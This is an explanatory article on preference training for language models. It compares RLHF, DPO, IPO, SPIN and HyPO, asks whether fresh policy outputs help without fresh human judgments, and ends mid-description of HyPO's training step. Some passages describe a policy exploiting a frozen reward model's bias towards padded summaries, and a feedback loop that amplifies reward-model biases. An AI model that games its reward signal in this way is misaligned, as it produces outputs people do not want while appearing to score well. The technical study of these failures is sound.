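# Fresh model outputs without fresh human judgments in alignment training

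## Who wrote the output and who judged it

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the kind of text that people prefer. It comes late in development, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of the main ways of aligning a model, that is, making it act as its users and developers intend.

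Preference training needs outputs and judgments of them. An output is a complete response that a model writes to a prompt. A judgment is a verdict on an output, usually that it is better or worse than another. In offline training, a developer collects a fixed set of outputs and human judgments beforehand and trains on that set alone. Asking people to judge every new output that the model writes during training would quickly get expensive. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw a model's behaviour change visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which had used about 256,000 samples. A third option is for the model to keep writing new outputs without any person judging them. Another model may score these outputs, or they may not be scored at all.

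### From two outputs to a reward model

A language model gives a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to the output $y$ for the prompt $x$. If the prompt is a long forum post with a request for a short summary, two draws from the policy produce two summaries, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A human labeller reads both and chooses one. The chosen summary becomes $y_w$ (the winner), the other becomes $y_l$ (the loser), and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ goes into a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired 40 contractors for this kind of work on its InstructGPT models, and that the resulting dataset of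 rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

A choice records only which output won. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects choices to numerical scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The hidden score $r(x,y)$ measures how good the output $y$ is for the prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $y_1$ scores one point higher than $y_2$, people prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores three points higher, they prefer it 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

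This is a simplification. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that it rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider it unreasonable for data pooled across many raters. Both papers still build on it.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a model to estimate them. They typically take the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that produces a single number in place of a next word. The result is a *reward model*, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training minimizes

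$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A pair with equal scores costs $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the winner's score is two points ahead, the cost falls to 0.13. After training, the reward model can give a number to any output for any prompt, including outputs that no person has ever read, and most of the middle ground rests on this.

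### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the reinforcement-learning route the reward model stands in for the labeller. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model, usually as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

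$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In words: expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ is a price that the developer sets. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it comes in two directions:

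$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \qquad \text{forward KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The objective uses reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. The two can differ widely. Suppose the reference model writes a certain odd summary once in 10,000 draws and an ordinary one the rest of the time, while the trained policy writes the odd one half the time. Reverse KL is then about 3.9 and forward KL about 0.7. The odd summary makes up half of the policy's outputs but would almost never appear in draws from the reference model. As Song and colleagues point out, estimating reverse KL therefore requires outputs from the policy itself, while outputs from the reference model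 are enough for forward KL. This makes fresh outputs useful even if nobody scores them.

The penalty dates from the first use of this method on language models and appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

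Most accounts of RLHF pair this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of outputs. The reward model scores each one, and the training code subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from its score. PPO then raises or lowers the probability of each output, with a limit on how far one update can go. The batch is then discarded, and the policy writes a new one. This repeated writing takes 60% of the compute, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). PPO makes about four passes over each batch, so by the last pass the outputs come from a slightly older policy than the one in training. A *fresh output* is therefore one that the current or a recent version of the policy wrote during training.

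### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no new outputs. Its derivation starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula also makes the role of $\beta$ concrete. Take two outputs whose rewards differ by one point. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Guo and colleagues use for DPO, the factor is about 22,000.

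Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is an expression for human choices that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else, and a developer can fit the policy to the dataset directly by minimizing

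$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and the average is over the triples in the dataset, as before. This is the reward-model loss with each score replaced by $s_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and its effect is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Every quantity in the formula concerns an output already in $\mathcal{D}$, so the policy generates no new outputs during training.

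A close relative, identity preference optimization (IPO), minimizes the squared distance between the difference of the two log-ratios and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO optimizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, partly because DPO can drift towards policies that give one fixed answer. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the target as $\beta/2$, so its values of $\beta$ do not carry over. IPO's best policy depends separately on the reference model and the source of the compared outputs, which is why *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study sampling.

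### Two questions, one table

DPO and PPO-style RLHF differ both in who wrote the outputs and in who or what judged them. These are independent questions, but the usual labels conflate them. Guo and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF online because the policy writes the outputs during training and a reward model scores them. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, classify the same procedure, PPO with a fixed reward model, as offline because they define offline learning as learning without further queries to humans. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* classifies methods only by who wrote the outputs. It labels PPO on-policy, DPO off-policy, and "online DPO", which applies the DPO loss to fresh outputs, a hybrid.

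The questions are clearer when kept separate, so the table has one row for each source of outputs and one column for each source of judgments.

| Who wrote the outputs | No judgment | Original human labels | Frozen reward model | AI judge | Fresh human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | – | Ordinary DPO and IPO; HyPO's preference loss | DPO on pairs that a reward model ranked in advance | DPO on pairs that an AI ranked in advance | – |
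| Current policy | HyPO's KL term | – | PPO-style RLHF; online DPO with a reward model | Online AI feedback; self-rewarding training | Iterated RLHF |

A *frozen* reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. An *AI judge* is a language model instructed to compare or grade outputs in place of a person. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, appears twice because it runs the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and uses unscored fresh outputs to keep reverse KL low. In online AI feedback, a separate language model ranks the policy's fresh outputs, and the policy trains on those rankings with the DPO loss or a similar one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-rewarding training, in which the policy grades its own outputs. Iterated RLHF sends fresh outputs back to human labellers at intervals.

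Three cells are empty. A fixed dataset without judgments contains no preferences to learn from. Original human labels don't cover fresh outputs, because each label applies only to the pair that a person read; carrying the information over to a new output takes something like a reward model. The top-right cell is empty by definition, because the top row has no fresh outputs. A *fresh human judgment* is a preference that a person gives on a fresh output during training, so new judgments of old outputs don't count.

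Standard RLHF falls in the middle ground, which is the bottom row without its last column. People finish judging outputs before the reinforcement learning begins, even though RLHF is sometimes described as online learning from people. In the InstructGPT work, the PPO stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model had learned from comparisons that labellers made earlier, and Yuan and colleagues describe freezing it at that point as the standard approach. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy, and InstructGPT did this to some extent. Most of its comparisons came from supervised policies, but some came from policies that PPO had already trained.

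When a paper reports that PPO-style RLHF beat DPO on the same dataset, extra human judgments cannot explain the result, because there were none. Tang and colleagues stress how unusual this is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that tries a new action learns the action's actual value from the environment, so fresh experience has an obvious advantage. In RLHF, a new output gets only an estimate from a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO.

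The rows differ in who wrote the outputs as well as in the outputs' age. Guo and colleagues separate two gaps between a fixed dataset and the policy that trains on it. The first exists before training starts if a different model wrote the dataset, which is often the case. The second opens as the policy changes during training, even if the first was zero. To check the first gap, they compared outputs from GPT-2 Large with outputs PaLM 2-S had written for the same prompts, and found that GPT-2 Large gave PaLM 2-S's outputs clearly lower probability than its own. A loss computed on such a dataset adjusts the policy on text it would seldom write.

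### The effect of new outputs and the effect of new judgments

Let $Q(o, j)$ be the quality of the finished policy when its training outputs come from source $o$ and its judgments from judge $j$. People, or a stand-in for them that was not used in training, measure this quality. Two differences in $Q$ matter.

The *effect of new outputs* is $Q(\text{fresh}, j) - Q(\text{fixed}, j)$: only the outputs change and the judge stays the same.

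The *effect of new judgments* is $Q(\text{fresh}, j') - Q(\text{fresh}, j)$, where $j'$ is judge $j$ after an update, such as a reward model retrained on human judgments of fresh outputs.

The two can interact rather than simply add up. Here is the forum post example again, with invented numbers. In the original pairs, people mostly preferred the longer summary because the short ones left out the main point, so the reward model learned to favour length. During training, the policy starts to write a padded summary three times as long as anything in the dataset. The reward model scores it 2.0 and a good, compact summary 1.0, which means it predicts that people would prefer the padded one 73% of the time. A labeller who saw the two side by side would pick the compact one, but nobody could have collected that judgment beforehand because the padded summary did not exist until the policy wrote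 it.

Now let a developer train four policies on many such prompts and measure how often people prefer each policy's outputs to the reference model's. These win rates are made up too:

| | Frozen reward model | Reward model retrained on fresh human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | 60% | 61% |
| Fresh outputs | 68% | 75% |

With the reward model frozen, new outputs add 8 points (60 to 68). New judgments then add 7 (68 to 75), for a total gain of 15. In the other order, the total is the same but the split is very different. The retrained reward model adds only 1 point on fixed outputs (60 to 61), because it has learned to penalize padding and the old dataset contains hardly any. New outputs then add 14 (61 to 75). Six of the 15 points appear only when new outputs and new judgments are both present, so they cannot be attributed to either alone.

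The definition of the second effect settles the order by starting from fresh outputs, because the bottom row is the path developers actually take. To fill the top-right cell, a developer would have to let a policy write fresh outputs and pay people to judge them, and it would then be odd to discard those outputs and train on the old ones.

Experiments rarely isolate the effect of changing the outputs or the judge. Comparing DPO with PPO changes the outputs, the judge and the training algorithm together. Tang and colleagues keep the algorithm the same by using the IPO loss with the same settings on both sides, and Swamy and colleagues do the same with DPO. The judge still differs slightly in these designs, because the fixed pairs keep their original labels while the fresh pairs get theirs from a model trained on those labels.

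*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, comes closer to the definition, since a single reward model ranks the outputs in both arms. Offline DPO climbed to roughly 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and held there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and was much noisier. New outputs therefore had a negative effect in that experiment. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy trains on live scores for its own changing outputs, amplifying whatever biases the reward model has. This is one side experiment with one reward model, and 16 outputs per prompt in the online arm, but it is enough to show that fresh outputs do not automatically help.

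Changing the judge also changes the outputs, which makes the judge's effect hard to isolate. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO twice, once with a large language model as the judge and once with a frozen reward model. The reward-model version won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version judged by the language model. Although the setups differed only in the judge, each judge steers the policy towards different outputs, so after the first few updates the two runs were training on different text. An experimenter can keep the source of the outputs the same while changing the judge, but keeping the outputs themselves the same would require a fixed dataset, and they would then no longer be fresh.

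## The argument that new outputs add no information

With a frozen reward model, there is a good argument that the effect of new outputs should be zero. Swamy and colleagues set it out before testing it. It has three premises:

1. All knowledge of human preferences in the system comes from the fixed dataset of judged outputs.
2. Fitting a reward model to that dataset can lose some of this knowledge but cannot add to it.
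3. Sampling from the policy creates no new human preferences.

If all three hold, fresh outputs scored by that reward model contain no information about people that the dataset lacked. Training directly on the dataset, as DPO does, skips the step that may lose information and avoids generating new outputs, so fresh outputs should bring no advantage.

### The data-processing inequality

The second and third premises rest on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A student who missed a lecture can copy, summarize or reorder a friend's notes, but has to go back to the lecturer to recover a remark the friend didn't write down.

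Let $U$ stand for what people prefer, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to it. Mutual information, $I(U;\mathcal{D})$, is the number of bits by which seeing $\mathcal{D}$ reduces uncertainty about $U$. The theorem applies whenever $\hat r$ depends on $U$ only through $\mathcal{D}$. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, prove it by splitting the information that $\mathcal{D}$ and $\hat r$ jointly hold about $U$ in two ways:

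$$I(U;\mathcal{D}) + I(U;\hat r\mid\mathcal{D}) \;=\; I(U;\hat r) + I(U;\mathcal{D}\mid\hat r)$$

The second term on the left is zero because $\hat r$ contains no information about $U$ beyond what is in $\mathcal{D}$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(U;\hat r) \le I(U;\mathcal{D})$.

Suppose that labellers prefer either concise summaries or padded ones, and that the two possibilities are equally likely, which gives one bit of uncertainty. A single comparison that indicates the right answer 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If a noisy fitting process then records that comparison correctly 90% of the time, the reward model contains only 0.32 bits. A million outputs scored by this reward model still contain at most 0.32 bits about which kind the labellers prefer.

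The random draws used in sampling have no connection to what people prefer, so, as Li and colleagues show, adding them to the dataset doesn't change the bound. They also describe what can happen when a training loop has no outside signal. A judge model derived its own grading criteria from conversations and then trained on its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the outputs it graded stayed the same.

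The inequality alone doesn't show that the two methods will perform equally well, which would require a result about the policies themselves. DPO also derives its policy from the dataset, so the same upper bound applies to both methods, and either could come closer to it. And mutual information doesn't measure quality. A policy that always wrote the answer people liked least would hold as much information about their preferences as one that always wrote their favourite.

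### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove two such results. The first leaves out the reference model. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, and direct training fits the policy to the human choices with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in place of a reward. The theorem has two assumptions:

- *Exact optimization.* Every stage of training reaches a true optimum of its objective.
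- *Matching classes.* The reward models that the developer can choose from are exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, for every policy $\pi$ that the developer can choose from.

The proof is short. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy directly now mean minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so both find the same one, $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

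$$\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning on new outputs only converts the reward model back into the policy that direct training would have found. If people choose summary A over summary B 80% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 4$, about 1.39, and the best policy writes A four times as often as B. Direct training fits a policy with $\sigma(\log\pi(A)-\log\pi(B)) = 0.8$, which gives the same four-to-one ratio.

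The second theorem compares RLHF with DPO when the reference model is included and $\beta = 1$. Matching classes are no longer enough, because DPO's policy has to combine the reward with the reference model's probabilities, and a limited set of policies may be able to express the reward but not the combination. The theorem therefore also assumes *realizability*, which means that the developer can choose the policies that best fit the human choices among all conceivable policies, both with and without the reference model in the formula. Suppose the reference model in the example favours B by four to one. The human choices multiply A's odds by four, so both methods give A and B a probability of 50% each.

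Both theorems hold however poorly the dataset covers the possible outputs. If those outputs also include a summary C that no labeller ever compared with anything, a policy that never writes C and a policy that nearly always writes C can fit the human choices equally well, so each method has many optima. The theorems show that the two methods have the same set of optima, but not which optimum a given training run will find. On outputs outside the dataset, that difference could matter a great deal.

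Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the assumptions about classes fail. They keep exact optimization and allow unlimited preference data. The result depends on which model is too limited:

| | Reward models can express the true reward | Reward models cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies can express the best policy** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
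| **Policies cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Tie if the classes match; otherwise either may win |

Mismatches are common in practice. InstructGPT, for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO can beat both methods in the bottom-right case when the classes match. Their version of online DPO labels fresh outputs according to people's true preferences, which counts as fresh human judgments here, so the result doesn't contradict the argument.

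### Self-play and supervised fine-tuning

A similar equivalence appears in a method with no reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which starts from a dataset of demonstrations, meaning example answers for the model to imitate. In each round the model writes its own output for every prompt. Training then treats the demonstration as the winner and the model's output as the loser, without anybody comparing the two. The loss for one pair is

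$$\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the demonstration, $y'$ is the model's output, $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, the choice in SPIN, this is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

Now take the linear loss $\ell(z) = -z$ instead, and let the current policy write every $y'$. The expected update is proportional to

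$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the second is always zero. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which statisticians call the score (unrelated to a reward model's score), averages to zero over a policy's own outputs because their probabilities must sum to one.

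A policy with two possible outputs shows the cancellation. Let one parameter $\theta$ control it, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$, and suppose that it currently writes A 80% of the time. Raising $\theta$ slightly changes $\log\pi(A)$ at a rate of $+0.2$ and $\log\pi(B)$ at a rate of $-0.8$. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, that is

$$0.8\times 0.2 + 0.2\times(-0.8) = 0$$

If 30% of the demonstrations are A and 70% are B, their average is $0.3\times0.2 + 0.7\times(-0.8) = -0.5$. Supervised fine-tuning therefore lowers $\theta$, and linear SPIN lowers it by the same expected amount. The fresh outputs add only noise, which raises the variance of an update based on one prompt from 0.21 to 0.37.

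The equivalence is exact only while the outputs are fresh. SPIN draws them once per round, and as the policy moves away from $\pi_t$, the second term no longer cancels out and pushes the policy away from its older outputs. Nothing limits this push under a linear loss, which is why Chen and colleagues rejected that loss. With their logistic loss, every pair starts the round with a margin of zero and therefore the same weight, so training begins in the same expected direction as supervised fine-tuning but diverges from it afterward.

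However, SPIN has the same target as ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, training settles only when the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that the demonstrations limit how well SPIN can perform. Even so, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which the model had already trained. Extra passes of supervised fine-tuning over the full dataset added no more than 1%. (The demonstrations came from dialogues generated with OpenAI models, although the paper calls them human.) These results don't violate the inequality, because the information was already in the demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning, as they ran it, had failed to extract it.

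### Testing the premises

Taken literally, the first premise is false. A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a great deal of writing about what people like and dislike, and it can draw on this when it scores an output unlike any in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues allow for this in their version, where all the reward model's information comes from either the preference data or the base model, and offline methods have access to both.

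That works as long as the reward model and the policy share a base model and a dataset. It fails if the developer builds the reward model from a larger model, trains it on additional preference data, or replaces it with an AI judge that has outside knowledge. Li and colleagues give a condition for such cases: an outside signal $S$ can raise the ceiling only if $I(U;S\mid\mathcal{D}) > 0$, that is, if it holds information about people's preferences that the dataset lacks. A reward model that learned everything from $\mathcal{D}$ doesn't meet this condition. But it may still hold plenty that the *policy* has yet to absorb. For a single update from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, their bound becomes

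$$I(U;\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; I(U;\pi_t) + I(U;\hat r\mid\pi_t)$$

so a frozen reward model can go on improving a policy for many updates without adding anything to the dataset's total.

The second premise is correct for mutual information, but mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted text and its plain version have the same mutual information with the text's topic, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who can't break the code can use that information only after the text is decrypted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that a learner with limited computation can gain usable structure from synthetic data, even though the inequality seems to make such data worthless. Scoring fresh outputs might likewise turn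 information in the preference pairs into a form from which a policy learns more easily. Swamy and colleagues consider a version of this idea, comparing redundant samples to extra filled-in squares in a Sudoku, but their test gave it little support.

Exact optimization is also an idealization, since real training stops after a limited number of steps. Swamy and colleagues reply that online and offline DPO are both optimized equally imperfectly, so imperfect optimization probably doesn't explain a difference between them. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the two runs train on different pairs, and the same number of steps could leave them at different distances from their optima.

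Finite data is a more serious problem for the prediction of a tie, because two methods with the same optimum under unlimited data can need very different amounts of data to get near it. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which an output has $d$ features but the true reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, ignoring constants and smaller factors. This gap arises even though neither model class is too limited and both methods use the same comparisons. The task is artificial, but it shows that equal information and equal optima do not guarantee equal results.

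### Information about people and information about the policy

The third premise still holds. With a frozen reward model, fresh outputs add no information about what people want, however many are sampled. They do show which responses the policy is currently likely to produce, which a fixed dataset cannot show.

Strictly speaking, even this information is not new, because anyone with the policy's parameters could compute the probability of every possible output. Swamy and colleagues point out that, given a reward model, one could in theory calculate the best policy without sampling. But their summaries run to as many as 53 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ sequences of that length, so sampling is the practical way to find the few that matter.

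The reward model's inflated score for the padded summary was already implicit in the model when training on the human choices ended, but nobody had a reason to look it up. Once the policy writes such summaries half the time, ten draws have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. The developer then knows that the policy writes padded summaries and that the reward model scores them highly, but more draws won't show whether people like them.

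Information about the policy's current behavior can help training without adding any knowledge of human preferences. The equivalence theorems rule out this benefit because they assume exact optimization, under which every method reaches the optimum. Swamy and colleagues tried to match the theorems' conditions closely by using the DPO loss throughout and training their reward models and policies from the same starting checkpoint on the same human preference data. The theorems predict equal performance, but the policies trained on fresh outputs performed better.

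## Outputs that nobody scores

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model ranked the fresh outputs, and the policy learned from the rankings. Song and colleagues study a way to use fresh outputs without ranking them. The developer samples from the policy only to measure how far it has drifted from the reference model, then trains it to drift less.

DPO's loss contains the reference model but compares the policy with it only on the outputs in the dataset. Reverse KL depends on the outputs the policy currently generates, so DPO's loss doesn't necessarily control drift.

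### Probability that leaks out of the dataset

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference model produces A and B each about half the time, and C about once in a million draws. Labellers compared only A and B, and chose A 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and C practically never.

Lowering the log-probabilities of A and B by 0.1 each multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. C is the only other output, so it gains the probability they lose.

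| | A | B | C | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Best policy | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0 | 0.19 |
| Leaky policy | 0.724 | 0.181 | 0.095 | 1.17 |

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between A's log-ratio and B's. That difference is $\log 4$ for both policies, so they have the same loss, although one of them produces C 9.5% of the time. Every policy of the form $(0.8c,\ 0.2c,\ 1-c)$ also has this loss, however often it produces C.

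Reverse KL separates the two policies easily. C's log-ratio is 11.5, which, multiplied by C's probability, contributes 1.09 of the leaky policy's total of 1.17. If the reference model never wrote C at all, the reverse KL would be infinite. Song and colleagues use this case to prove that a policy can fit the preference data well and still have an objective value of minus infinity. Real language models give every sequence some tiny probability, so the KL stays finite, but the problem remains. If the reference model writes C once in a trillion draws, the KL rises to 2.5.

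The developer could detect the leak by drawing a few samples. The chance that $k$ draws include C is $1 - e^{-0.1k}$, which is 63% for ten draws and 95% for thirty. The developer can compute each draw's log-ratio without knowing whether C is good.

Earlier counterexamples assumed that the implied rewards were very wrong, or that people always agreed. Here people disagree 20% of the time, and the implied rewards of A and B are each off by only 0.1. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. A language model's outputs share parameters, so training on A and B also changes C, possibly for the better. Song and colleagues simulated 100 outputs described by 16 features, with comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred outputs in the dataset and raised that of the best output, which was outside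 it. In a second simulation the outputs had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of the outputs outside the dataset with no evidence that they were good. Sampling can show a developer that probability has moved outside the dataset, but not which of these two situations applies.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn the example into a general result through *coverage*, which describes how well the outputs in a dataset represent those that a given policy would write. They assume that the reference model wrote the dataset. *Global coverage* then requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

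$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and output } y$$

"Every policy" includes one that always writes C, so the constant in the example is a million. *Local coverage* applies the same condition only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference model is at most some limit $\varepsilon$, and its constant is written $C_\varepsilon$. With a limit of 0.5, a policy can write C at most about 5% of the time, so the constant falls to about 50,000.

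Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes it. The two guarantees are

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big) \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big)$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{reward}}$ are the mean squared errors of DPO's implied reward and of the reward model, both measured on the reference model's outputs. The local constant is never larger than the global one. A smaller upper bound wouldn't by itself prove that RLHF does better, but the three-output example supplies the other half of the argument, because it shows that DPO has no guarantee at all without global coverage.

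The separation assumes that all the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The best policy for such a reward model can multiply an output's reference probability by at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, so its reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$, and local coverage is enough. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, C has a probability of at most 7 in a million, even if the reward model mistakenly gives it the top score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on this example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. They consider bounded scores realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no such step, and the leaky policy implies a reward for C that is 11 points higher than A's.

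This protection keeps the local constant finite, but the constant can still be enormous when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Song and colleagues' own experiments, a score limit of 1 allows a factor of $e^{40}$, which is no restriction in practice. A modest average drift also doesn't rule out an extreme ratio for one output. By their calculation, a policy with a reverse KL of 1 could write some output 10% of the time even though the reference model writes it about 22,000 times less often.

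### HyPO

RLHF differs from DPO in having both a bounded reward model and a KL penalty on fresh outputs. Hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO, adds only the penalty. Song and colleagues prove that DPO with a hard limit of $2R'/\beta$ on reverse KL has the same form of guarantee as RLHF, with the local constant in place of the global one. Nobody knows the right value of $R'$ for a real task, so the practical algorithm replaces the limit with a price, $\lambda$, on each unit of drift. Each training step goes as follows:

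1. Draw a batch of preference pairs from the fixed dataset.
2. Compute the DPO log-likelihood $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ on them, which is the DPO loss with the sign reversed.
3. Draw prompts from the dataset and let the current policy write new outputs for them.
4. Compute the drift term on these outputs: $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$
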